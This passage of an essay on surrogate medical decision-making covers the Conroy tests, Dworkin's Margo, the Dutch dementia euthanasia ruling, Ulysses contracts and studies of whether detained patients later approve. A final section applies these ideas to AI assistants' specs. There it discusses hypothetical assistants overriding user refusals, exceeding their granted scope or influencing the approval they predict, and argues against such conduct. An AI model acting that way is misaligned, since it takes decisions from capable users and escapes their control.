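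A decision based on a patient's wishes also requires someone to gather and test the evidence of those wishes. Charles thought it would have been almost impossible for Lindsey Briggs to present the family's case without publicly funded lawyers. He also accepted that doctors who disagree with relatives will often rely on medical and ethical considerations until a court has examined what the patient wanted. According to Garden Court Chambers, the Court of Appeal later held that doctors may withdraw tube feeding without going to court if nobody disputes the decision, but that disputed cases should go to a judge.

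### The three tests in Conroy

Claire Conroy left much less evidence of her wishes than Briggs did. She was 84 and lived in a New Jersey nursing home. She had severe dementia, a gangrenous leg and a feeding tube through her nose, and she lay curled up in bed, unable to speak. She moaned when staff moved her and sometimes smiled when they combed her hair. Her doctors could not tell whether she felt pain, or how much.

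Conroy's nephew and guardian, Thomas Whittemore, asked a court for permission to have her feeding tube removed. He had already refused an amputation for her because he was confident she would not have wanted it, and she had survived the gangrene despite her doctors' predictions. The trial judge agreed to the removal, but Conroy died with the tube in place while the case was on appeal. The New Jersey Supreme Court still decided the case, *Matter of Conroy* (1985), because the same problem was bound to recur.

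The judges allowed a guardian to stop life-sustaining treatment if the patient met any one of three tests.

| Test | Evidence that she would have refused | What else the guardian must show |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear | Nothing about her welfare |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence | The burdens of her life with treatment markedly outweigh its benefits |
| Pure-objective | None | The same, and her pain is so severe, recurring and unavoidable that treatment would be inhumane |

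The subjective test is a form of substituted judgment. Siegal's law review note *In re Conroy* (1986) lists the evidence the test allows, including living wills, conversations, religious beliefs, earlier medical decisions and reactions to other people's treatment. The judges in *Conroy* admitted that they had been wrong nine years earlier to disregard what Karen Quinlan had told her friends.

The other two tests concern best interests. The burdens are the pain and suffering of the patient's life with treatment, minus the pain that stopping treatment would probably cause. The benefits are any physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction she still has. The less anyone knows about her wishes, the worse her life with treatment must be before a guardian may stop the treatment.

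This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A daughter's memory of one conversation may be too little to justify stopping a treatment that her mother tolerates well, but enough if the treatment is causing her mother great suffering. Under a single standard of proof for wishes, like Missouri's in the Cruzan case, the conversation would not count in either situation.

The judges confined the tests to nursing home residents who would probably die within about a year. They also required that a public ombudsman investigate each case as possible abuse and that two outside doctors confirm the patient's condition. Briggs would not have qualified, however clear his wishes were, because he had perhaps a decade to live. Conroy would not have qualified either, because the judges found the evidence inadequate under all three tests.

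Justice Handler, in a partial dissent in *Matter of Conroy*, objected that pain had become the only real measure of a patient's interests. He cited a hospice that reported completely controlling pain in more than 99 percent of its dying patients. If doctors can nearly always relieve pain, the pure-objective test will almost never allow them to stop treatment. Handler also argued that some people dread dependence and the loss of privacy more than pain. He wanted guardians to consider other facts too, such as permanent loss of conscious thought, organ failure and extreme physical decline.

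The majority feared that judging the quality of another person's life would put isolated and disabled people at risk. Handler replied that medical evidence could keep such judgments within limits. But he described Conroy as unconscious, although one of her doctors testified that "she responds somehow". His criticism of the pain test is convincing for patients who are certainly unconscious. The majority's caution seems right for a woman who smiles when someone combs her hair and whose views on dependence nobody knows.

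### The challenge from disability rights

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). Under paragraph 21, when a person's will and preferences remain unclear after significant efforts to discover them, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests.

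The committee also wants to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making, in which people help a person decide instead of deciding for them. A supporter might explain the choices in simpler language, give the person more time, or interpret gestures that a stranger would miss, but the person still makes the decision. The committee has not softened its position. A 2025 compilation by the International Disability Alliance includes the committee's advice to North Korea to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making". That phrase covers anyone who decides in another person's place, including a surrogate who chooses what the patient would have wanted.

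The objection is partly about equality. People without disabilities are free to make foolish choices. English law allows others to decide for someone only if an impairment of the mind or brain makes that person unable to decide, so only people with impairments can have their choices replaced by somebody else's idea of what is good for them. The history of the best interests standard supports the objection, since English judges used it to approve the sterilization of F, a healthy woman who could not consent.

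The English law of best interests has moved closer to the committee's view since *Aintree*, but the two still differ. Charles mentions people without capacity who say "I want to go home" when a judge thinks that going home would be bad for them. Under the Act, the judge may keep them where they are. Under the committee's approach, others would ask what help these people would need to live at home. That is a better question to start with. Section 4 already encourages it by requiring participation, though it doesn't require the decider to ask it.

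Defenders of best interests reply that some patients have no will that anyone can find. Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about chemotherapy, and a newborn baby has no views at all. Whoever decides for such patients must rely on something else, most obviously the patient's welfare. Calling that decision the patient's will makes it harder to challenge, because critics can no longer say openly that someone else chose badly.

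Other patients want incompatible things. Mrs W, the Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, accepted blood and then refused it within half an hour. Support might have helped her settle on one answer. If not, somebody would have had to choose which answer to follow, and a supporter who did so would have had as much power over her as a surrogate does.

These replies justify keeping the best interests standard for people whose wishes nobody can discover or reconcile, but not using it against someone who has a clear and steady preference and only needs help to express it.

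### Preference predictors and best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that the predictors researchers want to build for substituted judgment could also inform decisions about best interests. They think this could make the decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. They argue that the benefit could be large because doctors in intensive care often have to make decisions based on a patient's best interests.

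The proposal mainly responds to the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. Critics say that a surrogate who is supposed to find out what a particular woman would choose is wrong to answer with what other women of her age and religion prefer. Weissglass and colleagues consider a strong version of this objection implausible, but argue that predictors could be valuable even if it were true. An outside judgment of a patient's welfare already relies on what is generally good for people, so impersonal information is acceptable there. They call this use a "safe harbour", where developers could improve the technology while the argument about substituted judgment continues.

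The proposal also avoids the objection that predicting what a patient would choose is not the same as the patient choosing, because a doctor who decides based on the patient's best interests does not claim that the patient has chosen anything.

A tool that shows what most similar patients want works less well where best interests depends on the patient's own point of view, as in England. Hale rejected judging James's wishes by those of a reasonable patient, and relying on the tool comes close to doing that. A doctor could use it as weak evidence when nothing better is available, but not in place of asking the family.

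Preferences can mislead even as a guide to welfare, as when people want CPR because they overestimate their chances of surviving it. Such a tool also would not tell Conroy's guardian whether she was in pain, which her doctors most needed to know. Calibration and biased data remain problems too, and Weissglass and colleagues treat the empirical and technical questions as unresolved. A safe harbor for testing these tools would have to protect patients from the tools' mistakes.

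### Capable patients who refuse

The best interests standard does not allow anyone to overrule a capable patient. Charles explains that it is unlawful to give such a patient treatment she has refused, however strongly her doctors disagree. He describes the patient's decision as her own conclusion about what promotes her best interests. But her refusal would bind her doctors even if she admitted that it was bad for her, since she may refuse for any reason.

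The best interests standard exists because someone must decide whether treatment may go ahead when the patient cannot give or refuse consent. Hale wrote that the Act enables a court to do for a patient what he could do for himself if he had capacity, but goes no further. A capable patient who refuses treatment has made the decision herself, so a court has nothing to decide for her. A valid and applicable advance refusal has the same effect, and everyone in Briggs's case agreed that one would have been decisive.

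According to the official notes, the duty to act in a person's best interests also applies when a carer reasonably but wrongly believes that the person lacks capacity. The Act can then protect the carer from liability because the mistake was reasonable, not because the patient's welfare outweighed her refusal. A doctor who knows that the patient has capacity has no such protection.

If Briggs had regained capacity during the four-day hearing, he could have chosen the hospice or the rehabilitation unit himself. His family's evidence about what he would have wanted, and the doctors' evidence about how happy he might become, would then have been useful only as advice to him.

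## When a present objection conflicts with earlier or later wishes

The judge in Paul Briggs's case did not have to overrule anything Briggs was saying or doing, but other patients who lack capacity do protest. A woman with dementia might push a needle away, or a man in a manic episode might shout that he is well. Doctors sometimes treat such patients anyway and say they are following the patient's own wishes, meaning the wishes the patient had before becoming ill or will have after recovering.

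### Margo

The best-known case in this debate involves no present objection. Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, could not keep her place in the mysteries she read, but a medical student who visited her wrote that she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while fully capable, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

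Dworkin argued that giving Margo the antibiotics would respect neither her autonomy nor her best interests. He thought people should be free to run their own lives so that they can shape them according to their own character and convictions, even when they choose badly. Margo can no longer do this, so he concluded that her earlier decision keeps its authority. If people should have this freedom because they know their own interests best, the document she signed would deserve little weight, because she knew almost nothing then about what would please her now.

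According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin let the earlier self govern only when the patient has entirely lost the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Failing a test of capacity is not enough, because someone may be unable to weigh up an operation and still manage her daily life.

Dworkin's argument about welfare distinguishes experiential interests from critical ones. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual golfer, whose life would be no worse if he had never cared for golf. Critical interests concern what makes a life good or bad as a whole, and people can be wrong about them. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin described a patient with dementia who wants care that would make him a serious burden to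 his family. Giving him that care might make the rest of his life more pleasant but his life as a whole worse. On this view, Margo's pleasures are experiential, while her wish not to end her life in dementia was critical and so matters more.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on her present mental and physical capacities. Margo can no longer care about the overall story of her life, so on this view it is no longer one of her interests, but her daily pleasures still are. Dresser also doubted that most people care about that story as much as Dworkin supposed. People who write advance directives know little about what living with dementia will be like.

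Her claim about interests goes too far, because it would imply that a Jehovah's Witness who will never regain consciousness has no interest in whether doctors give her a blood transfusion. Her point about ignorance is stronger, because Margo could not have known she would be so happy. It doesn't refute Dworkin, who could say that Margo was objecting to the condition itself and not predicting misery. But it does mean somebody should find out which she meant.

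Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputed Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo have lost both their autonomy and their ability to form critical interests. She distinguished the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. For example, a man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's who once valued his independence most may now care most about his family, yet be too confused to arrange a visit. Dworkin would follow the earlier value, whereas Jaworska would follow the present one and have a surrogate help him act on it.

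Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about whether a person needs a sense of her whole life to have critical interests. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient who has lost that sense but still cares deeply about certain things, and not just because they are pleasant. Jaworska seems right about such patients, since a person can love her daughter without remembering her whole life. Jaworska's argument protects people with moderate dementia better than those with severe dementia, who may enjoy things without valuing them, and it can be hard to tell which group a patient like Margo belongs to.

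A patient who begs for antibiotics that her document refuses is objecting to that refusal, whereas Margo's happiness only shows how her life is going. Dworkin considered this harder case in 1986, when he asked whether an earlier refusal could bind doctors even if the patient later pleads for treatment. His theory gives a patient's plea no more authority than her contentment, which is the hardest part of the theory to accept.

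Ethicists are still arguing about the problem. Another scholar complained that Shelton and Geppert had avoided the question that divided Dworkin and Dresser in their work on advance directives about food and nutrition for patients with dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2025) reject that complaint.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. She had asked for euthanasia in writing. According to Aleteia's *Dementia patients can still be killed even with a change of mind* (2020), she had also written that she wanted to decide for herself, while her mind was still sound and at a moment she judged right. Prosecutors said she gave mixed signals once she was in the home. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and members of her family later had to hold her down.

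Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) note that the geriatrician was the first doctor prosecuted under the Netherlands' 2002 euthanasia law. Prosecutors charged her with murder and argued that she should have done more to establish that her patient still wanted to die. A district court acquitted her in 2019, and the Procurator General then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law. According to *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, five bodies ruled on the case in four years.

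In its English summary, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may carry out a written request from a patient whose dementia prevents her from expressing her will, on several conditions:

- The request must specifically ask for death in that situation. Doctors may interpret it using its wording and anything else that reveals what the patient intended.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. The suffering usually comes from another illness, but severe dementia can be enough.
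- There is reason to consult two independent physicians beforehand, not just one.
- The doctor may have to refuse if the patient's words or behavior show that her actual condition does not match the one she described.

The judges added that a doctor should prepare for irrational or unpredictable behavior, which might be a reason to medicate the patient first. They upheld the doctor's acquittal and quashed a reprimand from the medical disciplinary board, according to DutchNews' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020).

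Aleteia's headline overstates the ruling, because a patient's behavior can still prevent euthanasia. The ruling also would not allow a doctor to end the life of someone as contented as Margo. But the judges treated behavior mainly as evidence of whether the patient had reached the condition described in her request, and did not treat resistance as a refusal in itself. Sedating a patient in advance also makes her less likely to show resistance.

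There is a serious argument for following the earlier request. According to the court's notice of the appeal, *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, Dutch legislators wanted to spare people from hopeless suffering if they had asked for this while capable. People with advanced dementia may push away a nurse who is trying to wash them. If any such movement canceled a written request, the law would fail many of the people it was meant to help. The woman in The Hague was sedated and may have been reacting to a needle, without thinking about whether she wanted to live.

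However, nobody could tell, and a mistake about killing someone does far more harm than a mistake about washing them. Her request also gave little authority for what happened. She had wanted to choose the time herself but lost the ability to do so, which left her doctor and family to decide when she would have thought the time was right. The arguments for obeying an advance refusal do not supply the missing authority. Doctors could obey Georgette Malette's card by leaving her alone, whereas this doctor had to act on the body of a woman who was resisting.

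Such cases are rare, with fewer than 20 between 2002 and the trial, according to Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases*. A Dutch euthanasia society told the Associated Press (2020) that the ruling should make doctors feel supported, but Buijsen says doctors are in a particularly precarious position when patients with severe dementia have left such directives.

### Self-binding directives

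A self-binding directive tells doctors what to do if the patient later resists, which neither Margo's imagined document nor the Dutch request did. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, define it as a psychiatric directive in which people consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

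Suppose Nadia has bipolar disorder. In two manic episodes she stopped sleeping, spent her savings and refused treatment for weeks. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write a directive listing her early signs, the drug that worked last time and the one that made her worse. She adds that her refusals during an episode should not stop the treatment. When the signs appear, the psychiatrist assesses her capacity to make treatment decisions. If she lacks capacity, the staff admit and treat her even though she objects. After she recovers, she can renew, change or cancel the directive.

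The main difficulty is that treatment may help most at the start of an episode, when Nadia may still be able to decide for herself. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) lists several proposed solutions. The most controversial would apply the directive whether or not she has capacity. Others rely on the danger she is in or on her long-term values, or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

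Loss of capacity is the best trigger for the directive. If Nadia can still understand and weigh the decision, she has as much authority today as she had when she signed, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason. Mr Justice Munby relied on a similar principle when he held that nobody can give up the freedom to revoke a refusal of blood. However, Nadia may come to harm while staff wait for her to lose capacity. She can reduce this risk by using the directive to ask staff to assess her at the first signs of illness and to describe how her thinking changes when she is ill.

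Laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia provide for self-binding directives. In the Netherlands, the compulsory mental health care law that took effect in 2020 lets a patient and a clinician write one together, but a judge must authorize the compulsory care. England has no equivalent. Its Mental Capacity Act makes advance refusals of treatment binding, but not advance requests for it, and doctors detain patients under the Mental Health Act because of mental disorder and risk, whether or not the patients asked for this earlier. Reforms that Parliament passed in 2025 encourage people to write "advance choice documents", which clinicians must consider but need not follow.

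Gergel and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder whether it was a good idea for someone to state that their advance care plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017, and 932 people with the condition completed it. Seventy-seven percent answered definitely or probably yes, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no.

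The researchers then analyzed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 people who supported the idea, 89 percent said illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One respondent already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary and wrote that this "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 opponents, 26 thought their judgment while ill could still be valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression. About half the opponents had practical worries, for example that a plan would be out of date by the time anyone used it.

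These figures probably overstate support. Only 5.6 percent of the people emailed completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and nearly all who explained their views were white British. The question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is good, and it did not mention force. Many respondents knew what force would involve, though, since 34 percent of those who gave explanations had been detained at least once.

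A directive binds only the person who writes it, so it doesn't need majority support to be legitimate. The 10 percent who dislike the idea can choose not to sign one. The survey therefore supports offering these directives, but not treating Nadia as if she had signed one.

The UN committee on disability rights rejects all involuntary treatment but also supports advance planning. These positions conflict when a disabled person's own plan asks for involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues think human rights advocates should take such requests into account, and they are right, provided nobody pressured the person into making them. One respondent feared this kind of pressure from a controlling family.

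### The "thank you" theory

Many patients who resist treatment have left no directive. In 1975 Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, proposed a theory of when doctors may detain them. Peele (1976), reviewing Stone's *Mental Health and Law*, describes the test as whether a patient who has recovered his reason would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

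Stone's own version required more than a prediction that the patient would later be grateful. Robitscher's review of *Mental Health and Law* (1978) quotes him asking whether a reasonable person, as ill as the patient, would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with known results. Stone also required that the illness be serious and reliably diagnosed, that the institution be decent, and that the patient's refusal be incompetent. A competent patient's refusal would therefore stand even if she might later be grateful for treatment.

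In *Developments in Law and Psychiatry* (1981), Stone defended overriding some treatment refusals without mentioning patients' later gratitude. He argued that treatment relieves needless suffering and takes no freedom of choice from a patient who cannot exercise any.

People often argue more simply that doctors may treat the patient now because she will approve later. This resembles the argument from hypothetical consent, but it depends on what she will say in the future. Her approval doesn't exist when the staff restrain her, so it cannot permit them to do so. At most, they can predict that she will approve, though researchers can check such predictions by asking patients afterwards.

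### What patients say afterwards

Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 104 patients in a state hospital and spoke to 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted that the hospital would help. Fifteen of these, fewer than half, had come to see it as helpful.

A larger American study, *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), included 433 voluntary and involuntary patients in Pennsylvania and Virginia. The researchers interviewed them within two days of admission and reinterviewed 62 percent some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in the hospital, 33 now thought they had needed it. Of 198 who had first said they needed it, only 9 now thought they had not. But among committed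 patients who had first said they did not need to be in the hospital, 61 percent still said so.

Even the patients who changed their minds did not seem grateful. On average, patients felt just as coerced at the second interview and felt no better about being admitted. A more recent South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, similarly found that by discharge two-thirds of the patients accepted that they had needed the hospital, but little more than a third were pleased to have been admitted.

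The largest study of the question is Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*. Between 2003 and 2005, they interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission. One month and three months after admission, they asked patients whether they now thought their admission was right or wrong. Answers ranged from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above 5 as approval.

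Fifty-five percent of patients approved of their admission after one month, and 63 percent did after three. The three-month figure ranged from 46 percent in Sweden to 86 percent in Italy, and was 54 percent in England. About 11 percent of patients chose the exact midpoint at three months, which leaves just over a quarter who thought their admission more wrong than right.

Many patients are missing from these figures. Of 4,651 who were eligible, half never had a first interview because they had left, were too ill or refused. Of the 2,326 who were interviewed, 1,497 answered the question after three months, and about 943 of them approved. If the other 829 had all disapproved, the approval rate would have been 41 percent. If they had all approved, it would have been 76 percent. Neither extreme is likely. The patients who dropped out resembled the rest on the few characteristics the researchers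 recorded, but those angriest about their admission had an obvious reason to avoid another interview about it.

In a linked national study in England, Priebe's team found that 45 percent of patients approved of their admission after one month and 50 percent after three. After a year, the team could interview only 396 of the 1,570 eligible patients, about a quarter, and 40 percent of those interviewed thought their admission had been justified. Patients who were dissatisfied with their care in the first week were less likely to approve a year later, but the severity of their symptoms made no clear difference.

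Patients who experienced more force may also approve less often. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covered 10 European countries, 57.7 percent of patients who had been medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of those who had not. In an interview study led by Katsakou, patients who thought their admission was wrong often believed something less coercive would have worked. Some patients may therefore agree that they needed help and still think the hospital wronged them.

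### When the treatment changes the judge

Approval after treatment would be weak evidence even if every patient gave it. If a drug made people content with whatever had happened to them, everyone forced to take it would approve afterwards, including people who had never been ill.

A patient's later approval is good evidence that treatment was right only if rightly treated patients are much more likely to approve than wrongly treated ones. Suppose 90 percent of rightly treated patients would later approve, but only 30 percent of wrongly treated ones. Approval is then three times as likely if the treatment was right. If the treatment also makes patients more agreeable, so that 80 percent of the wrongly treated approve, the ratio falls to 90/80, or about 1.1, and approval is almost no evidence that the treatment was right. The same problem arises when an AI system can influence the approval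 it predicts.

Psychiatrists can reply that treatment for psychosis is supposed to change the patient's judgment. A man who thought his food was poisoned can better judge his admission once he no longer believes this. That is true, but his agreement with the doctors is not enough to show that his new judgment is better. The best evidence is what he thought before he became ill. If he has returned to views he held for years, his approval deserves much more trust than if the treatment has given him new ones. His approval should also last after he leaves the hospital and no longer depends on the staff. In the European study, half the patients were still in the hospital at the one-month interview.

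The American researchers tested a simple version of this worry, that patients approved only because they were in a better mood. If so, they should also have remembered their admission as fairer and less coercive, but they did not. A general change of mood is therefore an unlikely explanation. Treatment, or weeks of hearing from staff that they had been ill, could still have changed their minds specifically about needing the hospital.

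Disapproval after treatment is harder to discount than approval, because if treatment tends to make patients more accepting, those who still object do so despite its influence. Dax Cowart was happy with the life his forced treatment gave him, but still thought his doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

### How much the patient authorized

Of these grounds for overriding an objection, a self-binding directive is most plausibly the patient's own decision. Nadia authorized the treatment and told staff to overrule her refusals. She had been through the illness before, and she can cancel the directive when she recovers.

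In Dworkin's example, doctors who withhold antibiotics from Margo are at least following a decision she made before she developed dementia. The woman in The Hague had asked in advance for euthanasia, but at a time she would choose. Neither woman authorized anyone to overrule her later resistance. Someone who fears dementia could strengthen her directive by writing that her later resistance should not count. But unlike Nadia, she would be giving instructions about a condition she had never experienced, and she could not review them afterwards.

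A prediction that the patient will later be thankful should carry the least weight, because she has refused treatment and never authorized it. If she lacks capacity, doctors may still have good reason to treat her, based on her illness and the harm it is likely to cause. They should give that reason openly, so that she or her lawyer can challenge it. They can't honestly present the treatment as her own choice on the ground that she will thank them later. In the European study, more than a third of the patients who answered still did not approve after three months.

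## Refusals and inferred permission in AI assistants

Most patients in the hard cases had lost the ability to decide, at least for a while. Someone who uses an AI assistant can usually still decide and answer a message. The assistant therefore has less excuse than a surrogate for acting on a guess, and is more like a doctor with a capable patient.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a detailed account of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. Anthropic has published one for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, dates the constitution to January 21, 2026 and reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training. Models can fall short of the behavior these documents describe. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully match the Spec,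 partly because no training process can cover every situation.

### Stopping at a refusal

In September 2025 OpenAI added rules for agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by sending mail or spending money. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare an agent to a consultant who works within limits agreed with a client. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) calls these limits the scope of autonomy. They set which tasks the assistant may take on, what it may spend or open, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant has to stay within them, with no exception for acts that appear to be good for the user. When a wider scope would give a much better result, the assistant should ask for one.

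This is close to the rule that protected Bob, who refused a feeding tube, since neither rule weighs the person's own good in the decision. It is easier to defend in one way. A doctor has some duties to patients who never hired her, which is why she may operate on an unconscious stranger. An assistant has access to a brokerage account only because the user granted it, so it is hard to see what could entitle it to act there against the user's instructions.

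OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Funer and Hempeler made the same objection to software that predicts patients' choices. The new version also never lets preferences inferred from context override an explicit instruction of the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

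OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. The assistant's own judgment can't override a user's refusal, but OpenAI's rules or a developer's instructions can. In a hospital, nobody can override a capable patient's refusal of surgery. Suppose a broker builds an assistant and instructs it to sell a customer's shares if the customer defaults on a loan secured against them. The customer's "don't sell" would not stop the sale, which may be fair if they accepted those terms when they borrowed.

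Anthropic relies more on judgment and less on fixed rules. Under its constitution, Claude should weigh the user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, the user's autonomy and the user's wellbeing. This resembles the English checklist for best interests, and it would worry Groll, who thinks a refusal should not be weighed at all. But the constitution limits the weighing by warning against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. In one of its examples, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way.

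The constitution is firmer about high-stakes actions. It tells Claude not to take them on its own if the people it works for have prohibited them or would do so if asked. Claude should therefore stop if it predicts a refusal, but it can't use predicted consent to override an actual refusal. This asymmetry avoids most of the problems with hypothetical consent, because if Claude wrongly predicts a refusal, the user's affairs stay as they were and the user can still give permission later.

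### Filling the gaps

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* supports teaching models to understand people's intentions as well as their words, because no set of instructions covers everything. When a request is unclear, the 2025 Spec lets the model assume that the user's goals are like those of "an average, reasonable human being".

Lady Hale refused to judge James's wishes by those of a reasonable patient. But James's family could describe what he valued, while an assistant booking a hotel for a new user may know nothing about that person. OpenAI also treats the assumption as a default that must never override even an implicit instruction.

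Unlike a surrogate, an assistant can also check its guesses with the person it is acting for. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user gives the dates and hotel area for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved account. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists its assumptions, including nonstop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks whether they are right. If the user says yes, the assistant has actual rather than hypothetical consent to book nonstop flights.

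According to Claude's constitution, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably has the final goal of making the whole program work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Similarly, the surgeon in *Murray v McMurchy* could have told his patient about her fibroids instead of sterilizing her.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can infer more about what a user wants, but it can also make more mistakes. Under the October 2026 Spec, as KIberblick describes it, the model should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded. It should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user makes it one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may ask for an answer written from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one based on its sense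 of what they would like to hear.

A standing permission may not apply once circumstances change. In one of the new Spec's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. English law similarly disregards an advance refusal if unforeseen events would have changed the person's decision. An assistant should be readier to doubt a permission than a refusal on these grounds, because asking about a permission takes the user only a minute, while acting against a refusal may lose the user whatever it was protecting.

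### Presuming capacity

An assistant cannot examine its user as the psychiatrists examined Ms B. It usually has only some text to judge from, and people write oddly when they are tired, joking or in a hurry. If doctors at the bedside sometimes inferred incapacity from a choice they disliked, an assistant could easily make the same mistake.

The 2025 Spec in effect presumes that users have decision-making capacity. The model may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. If someone is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest how to approach them, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. These rules leave room for the strenuous arguing that Robert Burt wanted from Dax Cowart's doctors, though users would soon find it unbearable if an assistant kept arguing.

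Some users lack capacity, and others are children. According to its release notes, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusions and mania, and two months later added principles for users aged 13 to 17. But recognizing such signs does not give an assistant a surrogate's powers. Suppose Nadia, who has bipolar disorder, becomes manic again and tells her assistant to put her savings into a friend's nightclub. The assistant can raise doubts or decline to make the payment, much as a doctor can decline an operation that a patient demands. It should not move her money to an account she can't reach, because that would be acting against her will based on a diagnosis made from a few messages.

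Nadia could prepare for this while she is well by asking the assistant to alert her sister if her spending suddenly changes. The assistant would then be following Nadia's own instruction when it sent the alert, and her sister could visit and judge how she is.

### Emergencies and reversible steps

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient if waiting would risk death or serious injury and they know of no refusal. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has no equivalent exception. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read a user's bank alerts but do nothing else with the account. If a series of withdrawals at 3 a.m. suggests that someone has stolen the card, the assistant can only try to wake the sleeping user, even if it has a way to freeze the card. By contrast, a neighbor who found the user's front door open in the night could surely close it.

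That seems too strict for this one card, but there are two reasons for it. A neighbor who guesses wrong affects one household, whereas a model that mistakes holiday spending for theft might freeze thousands of cards on the same weekend. More importantly, the user chose the assistant in advance, unlike an emergency patient, who gets whichever surgeon is on duty. Even researchers testing emergency treatments must ask for consent in advance when they can identify likely patients. An assistant's developer knows who its users are and can ask each of them during setup whether the assistant may freeze a card when they don't answer, and an assistant with that permission no longer needs an emergency exception.

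Doctors and assistants also have opposite defaults. A doctor with real doubt about a refusal of blood should treat, while OpenAI wants a model to do nothing if two of its highest-level rules conflict. The reasoning is similar, since each default risks the mistake that is easier to correct. For an assistant, that mistake is usually failing to act, but a missed tax deadline can be as hard to undo as a mistaken payment.

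When the assistant does have permission, the Spec tells it to prefer steps it can reverse. If a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply offers to show a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Lord Goff similarly held that surgeons should do no more than is reasonably required before an unconscious patient wakes up.

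However, being able to undo an action does not make it permissible. Archiving emails instead of deleting them is a cautious way to obey a user who wants a tidy inbox. But if the user has said to leave the inbox alone, archiving disobeys them too, though it does less damage.

Mowshowitz regrets that the October 2026 version moved the control of side effects to a level that users can override, but the change seems acceptable. Some dialysis patients gave their doctors and families complete leeway, and a user who prefers speed to safety may give an assistant the same. But the user should make this choice explicitly, as OpenAI requires for defaults at this level. An assistant should not infer from a user's impatience that they no longer care about backups, because the user has not given it that leeway.

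### Asking too often

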